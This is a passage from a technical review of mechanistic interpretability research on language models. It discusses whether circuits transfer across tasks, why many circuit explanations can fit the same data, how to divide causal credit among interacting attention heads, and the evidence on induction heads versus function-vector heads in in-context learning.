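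A band's own edges also had a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Makou and colleagues attribute this to their ablation method because the advantage vanished when they set the other activations to zero. But zero ablation also reduced the larger models' accuracy to almost nothing, which left little to compare. With average ablation, the advantage reached about 7 points in two models, though it wasn't statistically significant. There may still be a little real specialization by frequency.

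### A check with two known routes

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a real one. Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two ways of reaching an answer. The first token of each prompt is a cue. With one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. With the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorized in training. Two prompts can be identical except for the cue and have different right answers.

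They trained ten small transformers on an even mix of the two rules, and seven learned both. They then tested whether the rules used different parts of each model. To pass, disabling the attention heads after the first layer had to damage copying but spare the memorized table, and disabling the feed-forward networks in the same layers had to do the reverse. Six of the seven passed. After this check, they ran the same circuit discovery and transfer tests as before.

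| | Circuits for the same rule | Circuits for different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy when run on the other circuit's prompts | almost unchanged | 58% |

The wrong option on each prompt was the answer the other rule would give, so 58% is little better than guessing. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, compared with the 81% to 97% for word frequency. Circuit size alone would produce an overlap of 0.14, so circuits for different rules overlapped little more than expected by chance.

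This shows that the procedure can distinguish two mechanisms that are about as different as they can be, but it might miss a subtler difference in a model trained on ordinary text, where two mechanisms might share most of their heads.

### Whole components or selected edges

The way researchers test a circuit can also hide differences between mechanisms. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 300 later components, and a circuit includes only one of those connections. Edge-level scoring keeps that connection and ablates the other 299. Node-level scoring keeps the head and all 300 connections, so it tests a much larger part of the network than the proposed circuit.

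Makou and colleagues scored the universal core, the edges common to all conditions, both ways. In the largest model, its accuracy was about 12% when they kept only the selected edges and about 97% when they kept every outgoing edge of the nodes involved, a gap of 85 points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. Node-level scores alone would suggest that the core was almost enough by itself and would hide the network's use of unselected connections. Node-level scores aren't always higher, however. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders rescored the indirect-object circuit, ablating connections instead of nodes raised its faithfulness.

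Whether a task appears to have one mechanism or several can also depend on the size of the units in the analysis. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks in five models, once from whole components (attention heads and feed-forward networks) and once from individual neurons. Parts that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of 89% of each prompt's circuit with components, but 4% with neurons.

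The component circuits were stable partly because they were much the same for every task. With one discovery method, ablating a task's own component circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit did far more damage than ablating another's. Counting components suggests that all tasks share one mechanism, while counting neurons suggests that almost every prompt has its own, and neither conclusion seems sensible.

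Li and Subramani also found that circuits from two discovery methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits from one method for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Which components appeared in a circuit depended more on the method than on the task.

Two prompts can use the same heads for different purposes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traced both the heads and the signals that make each head attend where it does. The same heads received systematically different signals in different clusters of indirect-object prompts. When the task was posed in four languages, the model reused many components, but the signals often depended on the language. Counting mechanisms by shared heads would therefore find one where counting by signals would find several.

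### Many explanations that all fit

The circuits compared so far differed because the prompts or the method differed, but several circuits can also pass the same test on the same model and prompts. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a subgraph of GPT-2 that could do the indirect-object task with every other edge set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. This gave two subgraphs, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name on 100% of prompts. They share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

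Chen and colleagues argue that both subgraphs are part of how the model normally works, unlike backup heads, which mostly become active after someone ablates the heads they replace. One of their results makes this doubtful. When they remove the first subgraph's edges, the model's accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges remain. Either the 96 shared edges are especially important, or the rest of the network interferes with the second subgraph when both run together. Some of the drop is also expected, because the search favors subgraphs whose removal harms the task.

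They also found a subgraph with only three edges that does the task, and they could still find good subgraphs after excluding any one of those edges. This probably reflects the test as much as the model. Accuracy requires only that the right name score higher than one wrong name, and a search over more than 32,000 edges has many chances to find a combination that achieves this, whether or not the model relies on it.

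Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and it computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total.

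The opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network, did not give a unique answer either. XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" or "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms using interchange interventions, which swap internal values between inputs. Both algorithms passed every swap, and there were 159 perfect ways to map them onto the neurons.

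Larger networks made the problem worse. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem, because several were equally simple. Training the network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. A language model has far more inputs on which two explanations could disagree, which may help, but it also has far more parts from which to build explanations.

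Whether it matters that several explanations fit depends on what someone wants from them. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations can be acceptable if each predicts the model's behavior or allows someone to control it. But a perfect score for one explanation doesn't establish the unity claim, because another explanation with a different number of mechanisms might score just as well.

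### What transfer can settle

The results of the two 2026 studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because the studies varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, which leaves the task's steps unchanged. Rai and colleagues changed the number of names, the wording and the position of the answer, any of which could require different steps. The results agree where the tasks are most alike. Sequence completion, also a form of copying, transferred both ways in all nine pairs that Rai and colleagues tested.

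These results are strong evidence against using overlap to count mechanisms. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48. Circuits for different frequency bands in the three largest Pythia models mostly transferred well, even though their average overlaps were similar, at 0.37 to 0.47. Among the pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, the median overlap was 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.54 for those that transferred both ways. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58.

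Transfer is better evidence because it tests what a circuit does, but a circuit that transfers may still contain several mechanisms, especially if it is large. For example, the circuit found on the mixture of arithmetic and entity binding works on both tasks and contains two mechanisms. Swapping internal states between the two sets of inputs, as in the copying task, is a useful further check because it tests whether the model represents the intermediate result the same way in both cases.

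Failure on new prompts is also ambiguous, because a circuit can capture the main computation but leave out a few edges that its own prompts didn't need. Missing edges are a harder explanation to defend when two circuits each fail badly on the other's prompts. Such failures are stronger evidence of different mechanisms if separate ablations, like those in the two-route experiment, also show that the two sets of prompts depend on different parts.

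Both studies also keep or remove each edge between whole components at all token positions at once. If two kinds of prompt used the same edge at different positions, or for different information, their circuits could transfer perfectly without revealing the difference. Makou and colleagues did not test for this kind of specialization inside components. They also did not extract circuits for prompts with worked examples, which would have roughly doubled the computation for each circuit, so their finding doesn't yet extend to in-context learning as measured by few-shot accuracy.

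## Dividing credit among mechanisms that interact

When a capability depends on several mechanisms, there is sometimes a clear answer to how much of it is due to each, but for some combinations of causes every answer depends on a choice that the facts don't settle.

*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 1994, reprinted from 1988) starts with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. The total effect is the sum of what each force would have produced alone. If gravity alone would produce an acceleration of 6 and electricity alone would produce 4 in the same direction, the particle accelerates at 10. Whether one asks how much gravity contributed or how much difference it made, the answer is 6.

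When causes interact, it may not make sense to divide an effect into a share for each cause. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper on genetics, gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other, it makes no sense to credit each with a share of the wall based on how much mortar and how much brick it contains. Lewontin thinks it makes no more sense to divide a person's height into inches from genes and inches from environment.

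A common way around this is to divide up the variation in height across a population instead. Analysis of variance, a statistical method, estimates how much of that variation is associated with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with a different one, whose answer depends on the population.

His objection also applies to attention heads. Suppose a model scores 10 on a prompt if heads A and B are both active and 0 otherwise. A is active on 90% of prompts and B on 50%, independently of each other. Analysis of variance attributes 82% of the variation in score to B, 9% to A and 9% to their interaction. If A were active on 50% of prompts and B on 90%, their shares would be swapped. The two heads have identical roles in the mechanism, so the difference between their shares comes entirely from the choice of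 prompts. Cronbach and Meehl's estimates of a construct's share of test variance likewise hold only for the population that took the tests.

Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects of genes and environment add. A gene then makes the same difference in every environment, and the analysis can recover that difference whatever the mix of people.

Philosophers disagree about whether one event can be more of a cause than another. Kaiserman (2016) argues in *Cause and Context* that causation doesn't come in degrees, but that several events can cause something together and contribute to it to different extents. Statisticians are still proposing ways to measure these contributions. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for dividing responsibility between two risk factors after the harm has occurred.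 One can always define a measure, but how it divides credit for the part of the effect that the causes produce only in combination depends on the definition chosen.

### Two heads, three cases

Suppose a model scores 10 on some task with heads A and B running, and 0 with both ablated. The heads could be related in at least three ways:

| | Effects add | Either head suffices | Only both together work |
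|---|---|---|---|
| Score with A alone | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Score with B alone | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Loss from removing A | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Loss from removing B | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum of the two losses, as a share of 10 | 100% | 0% | 200% |
| Interaction | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

The interaction between two heads is the score with both, minus the scores with each head alone, plus the score with neither. It is zero only when their effects add.

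The table also shows what happens if someone proposes head A alone as the circuit. Its faithfulness is the score it achieves without head B, divided by 10, and its necessity is the loss from removing it, divided by 10. Head A is 100% faithful and 0% necessary if either head suffices, but 0% faithful and 100% necessary if both are needed. Using only one of these tests would therefore give a badly misleading picture of one of the cases.

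Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) defines a member's share as its average marginal effect over all possible orderings. Suppose two heads, A and B, have a combined effect of 10. If either head suffices, A adds 10 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its value is 5. If the model needs both, A adds nothing when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, so its value is again 5. A's value is also 5 if each head independently adds 5. But removing A would reduce the effect by nothing in the first case, 10 in the second, and 5 in the third.

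Shapley values are appealing because they always sum to the total. *Circuit Fingerprints* uses them for this reason to divide an attention head's importance among three signals, which determine what the head looks for, what it matches against and what it copies.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) calculates a head's value as its own effect plus half of its interaction with each other head. For two heads, this gives 10 − 5 = 5 if either head suffices and 0 + 5 = 5 if the model needs both. The paper's method shrinks a model by removing the heads with the lowest values, but these values don't show whether removing one of two interacting heads would leave performance unchanged or severely damage it.

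### Self-repair

In trained language models, a component's contribution can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured both for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is the change in that logit when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although McGrath and colleagues had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

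When one attention layer was ablated, later layers partly compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. For ablated layers in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2 to the logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6, so an ablation would understate the layer's contribution by a factor of more than three.

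Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair for a single head as the difference between what the head adds to the logit of the right answer and how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. In its worked example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating the head lowers it by only 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3. If ablating a helpful head lowers the logit by more than the head added, self-repair is negative, which means that later components did worse without the head.

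Ablating a component can also have no effect under two very different mechanisms. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component x whose output reaches the final answer both directly and through a later component. In one version, the later component always cancels x, so x contributes nothing overall and the answer is 0 with or without it. In the other, x produces the whole answer when it runs normally, and the later component supplies the same value only if someone ablates x.

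When a layer is ablated and another circuit compensates, it can be unclear which of the two is the responsible component. Under Sober's distinction between contributing to an effect and making a difference to it, the layer made the contribution in the intact network, even though its presence made little difference.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for the three cases in a real circuit by sorting its connections by how they combine at the component that receives them. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs.

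Standard circuit discovery corrupts one edge at a time in an otherwise normal run. It finds all the edges of an AND gate, because breaking any of them breaks the gate, but it can miss the edges of an OR gate, because the remaining inputs can still activate it. Restoring one edge at a time in a corrupted run finds the OR edges but can miss the AND edges. Both procedures find ADDER edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran both procedures and labeled an edge AND if only corruption found it, OR if only restoration found it, and ADDER if both did.

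They then removed one or two edges entering the same component in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little. Some of this follows from the labels, since an edge counts as OR only if corrupting it alone seemed harmless, so the results for pairs of edges are more informative.

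Based on the known roles of the heads, the OR gates almost always received edges from components with the same role, while the AND gates typically received edges from components with different roles. This fits the idea that OR inputs are backups for one another and that AND inputs are different steps of one process.

The gates also explain why circuits need more than one test. A circuit that includes only one input of each OR gate can be perfectly faithful but fail a necessity test, as in Wang and colleagues' example of two identical circuits. If a circuit includes only one input of each AND gate, it can pass the necessity test but fail on faithfulness. Only a circuit that contains every input of every gate is sure to pass both. Chen, Yang and colleagues call the necessity test "completeness", but it is simpler than Wang and colleagues' criterion of the same name.

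Removing circuits found with both procedures did more damage than removing equally large circuits found with corruption alone. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so measuring faithfulness had not revealed the missing OR edges.

ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which gives some support to dividing credit into shares that add up. However, one search method found roughly equal numbers of the three edge types and another found far more ADDER edges, so it is hard to say how much of the circuit is additive.

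### Additive in logits, redundant in accuracy

Whether heads seem to interact also depends on what one measures. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on a small in-context learning task. Each sequence showed two images with randomly assigned labels, then a third image from the same class as one of them, and the model had to give the matching label. All eight second-layer heads came to behave at least a little like induction heads.

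The full network was right 99.99% of the time. It was right about 98% of the time with only its strongest second-layer head running, and also with that head ablated and the other seven running.

Singh and colleagues call the heads additive, because the weaker ones together make up for the loss of the strongest. In terms of accuracy, though, this looks more like the case where either suffices. Both descriptions can be right, because accuracy has a ceiling. Suppose that A adds 6 to the logit difference and B adds 4, regardless of what the other does, and that the rest of the network favors the wrong answer:

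| Rest of the network favors the wrong answer by | Right with A alone | Right with B alone | Right with both | What accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Either head suffices |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | A does everything |
| 8 | No | No | Yes | Only both together work |

The heads are perfectly additive in all three rows, but someone who measured only accuracy could report that A accounts for none of the behavior, all of it, or all of it jointly with B. Few-shot accuracy and the logit difference can therefore give different shares even when both are measured correctly.

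Singh and colleagues also trained the network from scratch with only one second-layer head active. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, though more slowly. They warn that researchers who only knock out parts of a network may wrongly conclude that a redundant component doesn't perform the function.

### How large the interactions are

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures how individual heads in the indirect-object circuit interact with the rest of the model. A head's necessity effect is the drop in logit difference from corrupting the head in a run on the normal prompt. Its sufficiency effect is the gain from restoring its normal output in a run on the corrupted prompt. The necessity effect equals the sufficiency effect plus this interaction.

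One name mover, a head that copies the right name to the output, had a sufficiency effect of 2.58 but a necessity effect of only 0.29. All nine heads that detect the repeated name ranked in the top 26 by necessity, but only one did by sufficiency, because these heads matter only when the later steps are working too. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.51 across all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

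Even the share credited to a large group can exceed 100%. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. By that measure, the circuit accounts for 129% of the heads' total effect. This happens because the other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

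Researchers can't measure every interaction, because 26 heads form about 67 million groups of two or more, and each group can have its own interaction. But Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the interaction between one head and the rest of the model is at most the product of three quantities: how far the head's output moves between the two prompts, how far the rest of the signal moves, and how sharply the response of the later layers curves. The interaction is therefore zero when that response is linear.

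Similar prompts therefore give shares that nearly add up. When the prompts differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. But similar prompts can hide parts of the mechanism. In the indirect-object task, swapping the two names brings the rankings close together and necessarily drops all four induction heads from the top 26. One of those heads ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

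Lewontin argued that additivity is a good first approximation only near the point where one makes it. Attribution patching relies on the same approximation when it uses the slope at a single point.

### Holding the backups fixed

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026), which also proposed the circuit recognition score, gives a method for crediting a head whose removal would activate a backup. It explains the problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw made no difference to whether the bottle broke. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle survives without her throw, and she gets the credit.

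The method does the same with attention heads:

1. Take a normal prompt and an altered prompt that changes the answer, and choose a set of heads to test.
2. Run the model on the normal prompt, but give the chosen heads the outputs they have on the altered prompt.
3. Hold some of the later heads at the outputs they had in the undisturbed run, so that they can't compensate. The philosophical term for these is witnesses.
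4. Record how far the logit difference falls. This is the necessity effect with backups held fixed. The sufficiency effect starts from the altered prompt instead and restores the chosen heads.
5. Repeat with many sets of chosen heads and witnesses and take the average, because researchers rarely know in advance which heads are backups.

In the indirect-object circuit, the backup name movers had higher ordinary necessity scores than the primary ones (0.74 versus 0.14). With witnesses, the primary heads scored higher (1.16 versus 0.60). The result with witnesses matches the usual account of the circuit, in which the primary heads move the name and the backups are mostly inactive.

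The backups don't all behave alike, however. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the primary heads were running. Another head fits the name "backup" much better than those three, because it harmed the task by 0.36 in the intact model and helped by 0.24 after the researchers ablated the primary heads.

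Holding heads fixed also solves only one of the problems with redundancy. Suppose head B is active only when A is ablated. If B is held at its normal output of zero, removing A causes the full drop of 10, so A gets all the credit. But suppose both heads are active in the intact model and either alone would be enough. Removing A then causes no drop, even with B held at its normal output. Detecting this redundancy requires removing A and B together, which is why the method tests sets of heads as well as using witnesses.

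Testing enough random sets is too slow in a large model, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues train a ranking instead. The program gives each head a score, draws sets that include high-scoring heads more often, measures each set's effect, and raises the scores of heads in sets with large effects. The sets start large, to catch effects that appear only when several heads fail together, and then shrink to separate the important heads from the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the sets shrink from 142 heads to 7. Training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for scoring every head individually.

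### Testing necessity and task specificity

The same study scores circuits on faithfulness and on two further measures. Its necessity score, which the researchers call "kill", is:

necessity = (intact score − score with the circuit corrupted) / (intact score − score with all heads corrupted)

Here the scores are average logit differences, and backups can respond. The result can exceed 1, as it does for the 26-head circuit above.

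Removing heads that the model uses for everything would destroy performance on any task, so a high necessity score doesn't show that a circuit is specific to one task. The specificity score, or "net", therefore subtracts the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks. Suppose removing a circuit for addition reduces the model's performance on addition by 90%. Of four other tasks, one gets 40% worse, one gets 20% worse, one improves by 10% and one is unchanged. The improvement counts as zero, so it can't offset the damage to other tasks. The score is 0.9 − (0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.75.

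In Qwen3-1.7B, one version of attribution patching matched the best methods on necessity for four of five tasks, but its specificity was negative on three, meaning that removing those circuits harmed the other tasks more than the target. The method tended to rank the same heads highest from task to task. If each circuit had been tested only on its own task, it would have looked like strong evidence for a dedicated mechanism.

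Specificity directly tests part of the boundary claim, the claim that a mechanism operates only in the cases the construct covers. But the result depends on which other tasks researchers include, and four tasks are a small sample of what a language model does.

The trained rankings were only slightly better than a much simpler method, ranking heads by their individual necessity effects. Averaged over three models and five tasks, with one setting per model, the trained rankings scored 0.65 on necessity and 0.48 on specificity, while the simpler method scored 0.64 and 0.47. Tuning the settings for each task raised the trained rankings' scores to 0.67 and 0.54.

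Holding all the eligible heads fixed as witnesses during training lowered faithfulness, necessity and specificity in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B it improved specificity but lowered the other two. This is less surprising given that backup heads could respond during the tests but were held fixed during training. A ranking of heads by their contribution in the intact model may not predict the effect of removing them.

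### Shares that survive interaction

Some statements about shares remain true however much the mechanisms interact. Two examples are "removing these heads reduces the model's performance by 40%" and "these heads alone reach 40% of the full model's performance", as long as the researcher also specifies the metric, the prompts and the ablation. These statements describe experimental results, but it is a mistake to treat the 40% as the heads' share of the total and credit the remaining 60% to the rest of the model.

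To divide credit into shares that add up to 100%, researchers also need to remove the mechanisms together. Suppose that removing one group of attention heads lowers the score by 30 points and removing another lowers it by 20. If removing both lowers it by 50, the shares are additive, at least for that metric and those prompts. If removing both lowers it by 80, the groups back each other up, and 30 of those points can't be credited to either group alone. If removing both lowers it by only 35, the groups probably depend on each other.

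A group of mechanisms can also have a clear share of the credit when its individual members don't. In both interacting cases with two heads, the pair accounts for the whole score of 10, and only the division between A and B is arbitrary. This requires the group to be reasonably independent of everything outside it, and the 26-head circuit isn't.

Shapley values are a reasonable convention for dividing a fixed total, but they should appear next to the interaction, which is better evidence about whether the heads form one mechanism. Two heads look like parts of one mechanism if the model needs both, and more like two mechanisms for the same job if either is enough. A 5 and 5 split is possible in either case.

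## Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a good case for trying out these measures because researchers have tested two rival mechanisms for it in many models. Induction heads were proposed first, and researchers can describe what they do almost step by step.

### How an induction circuit works

Suppose a model reads the tokens "green lamp by green" and has to predict the next one. As in the "Mr Dursley" example, an induction circuit does this with two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, leaves a record at each position of the token just before it:

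| Position | Token | Record added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | none |
| 2 | lamp | previous token: green |
| 3 | by | previous token: lamp |
| 4 | green | previous token: by |

The second is the induction head. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each earlier token. At position 4, the induction head's query matches keys recording that the previous token was "green". Only position 2 has such a key, so the head attends to "lamp" and raises that token's logit. Olsson and colleagues call the two parts of this behavior prefix matching and copying.

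One layer is not enough, because a key in the first layer normally contains information only about its own token. A head there could find the earlier "green" but couldn't use that match to attend to the token after it. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism with the same result, in which an earlier head finds the first "green" and copies its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

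The rule works for any tokens, so researchers look for induction heads using random ones. Yin and Steinhardt repeated sequences of 50 random tokens and scored each head by how much of its attention went from a token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first, averaged over 1,000 sequences. A high score shows that a head behaves like an induction head on random text, but not how it does so or what else it does.

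Some of the theory is also precise. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training, and found in experiments that three of these dimensions account for the induction head's appearance. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context's length.

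### The case made in 2022

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, a quantity now called the token-loss difference. They knew that most researchers used "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples. They preferred their measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but accepted that it doesn't isolate any particular behavior.

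"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between early and late tokens in a passage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed roughly constant. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as early in it (e^0.4). Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no abrupt rise.

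The final value of 0.4 was about the same in small and large models, which surprised Olsson and colleagues. Larger models are much better at learning tasks from examples, so this was an early sign that the token-loss difference measures something other than that ability.

Two changes can happen together without one causing the other, so they also intervened. They altered the attention heads so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it:

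new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. This change supplies what the previous-token head normally provides, so a single layer can form an induction head. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence came from ablations. In small models made only of attention layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the token-loss difference. They had no ablations for their largest models and relied on examples instead, such as three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that all passed the induction test on random tokens. One copied repeated text. Another attended from a German sentence to the matching words in its English and French versions. The third was tested on lines like "July bird: 0" and "gray strawberry: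 3", where the number depended on the categories of the two words, and it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. They suggested that induction heads can match things that are merely similar, which would let the same mechanism do much more than copy.

They rated the strongest evidence they had for each claim:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
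|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues were comfortable calling induction heads the primary mechanism in the small attention-only models, but considered the ablations "only suggestive" for models with feed-forward layers. In-context learning in those models could also come from attention and feed-forward layers working together. Ablating one head can also understate its importance when other heads do a similar job, as it would for the additive induction heads in Singh and colleagues' small network if someone measured only accuracy. Olsson and colleagues also worried that the jump might mark the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then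 be one of several results, and the others might account for more of in-context learning in a large model.

### Ablations in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in two larger but now old models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and switched to measuring few-shot accuracy. They ranked the heads by prefix matching on random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

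In one task, the model sees ten four-letter sequences, labeled "Foo" if they repeat two letters (X H X H) and "Bar" if they don't, and has to label an eleventh. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Accuracy on the repetition task | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads ablated | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| 1% of heads ablated at random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
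| Top 3% of induction heads ablated | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| 3% of heads ablated at random | 79.7% | 84.1% |

They also left the heads in place and blocked only their characteristic attention, from a token to whatever followed similar tokens earlier. Blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads did roughly as much damage as ablating them (65.3% in Llama and 72.1% in InternLM2). This is good evidence that the heads help by matching and copying.

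Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. When the task was judging whether a sentence is subjective, ablating 1% of Llama's heads removed 63.8% of that improvement if the heads were induction heads and 11.8% if they were chosen at random. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning, but noted that other mechanisms might also contribute.

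Their experiments have two features that favor induction heads. The right label nearly always appears among the examples, so a head that finds a similar example and copies its label can solve the task. They also didn't check whether the heads they ablated had other functions.

### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt made that check. Their function-vector score measures how much one head can restore a task after someone has scrambled the examples. For each task, such as translating English words into French, they:

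1. Averaged the head's output over prompts with correct examples.
2. Shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer showed the task.
3. Ran the model on a shuffled prompt, then ran it again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1.
4. Took the rise in the model's score for the right answer as the head's function-vector score on that prompt.

The results were averaged over prompts and tasks. Function vectors are also close to sufficient for in-context learning in many models. Adding the combined average outputs of the top 2% of function-vector heads to a model reading shuffled examples recovered most of its normal accuracy, except in Pythia 2.8B.

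In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were related. A typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

This correlation matters when researchers ablate more than a few heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, a function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction ranks about 82nd, so ablating the top 10% of induction heads (102 of them) would also remove it. The damage would then appear to come from losing induction heads. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads (about 20 in a model of this size) when ablating induction heads, and vice versa.

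They evaluated the ablations on 19 tasks with 100 prompts each. Eleven were tasks they had held back when choosing the function-vector heads, and eight were new. They ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads:

- Without the exclusions, ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads, though less than ablating function-vector heads. The two effects converged as they ablated more heads.
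- With the exclusions, the damage from ablating induction heads fell to about the level of random heads in models above a billion parameters, and the gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size.
- In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

The token-loss difference was measured on 10,000 passages. In the smallest models, neither kind of head mattered more than random heads. Above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than the other kind, but their lead narrowed as models grew.

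The few-shot comparison favors function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. It would be surprising if function-vector heads didn't matter more for few-shot accuracy. Testing on different tasks reduces this advantage but probably doesn't remove it. The result for induction heads is harder to explain this way, since they mattered no more than random heads.

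### Why the two measures disagree

Part of the explanation is arithmetic, because the token-loss difference ignores damage that is the same early and late in a passage. Suppose that ablating each kind of head had these effects:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Function-vector heads ablated | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
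| Induction heads ablated | 3.05 | 2.85 | 0.20 |

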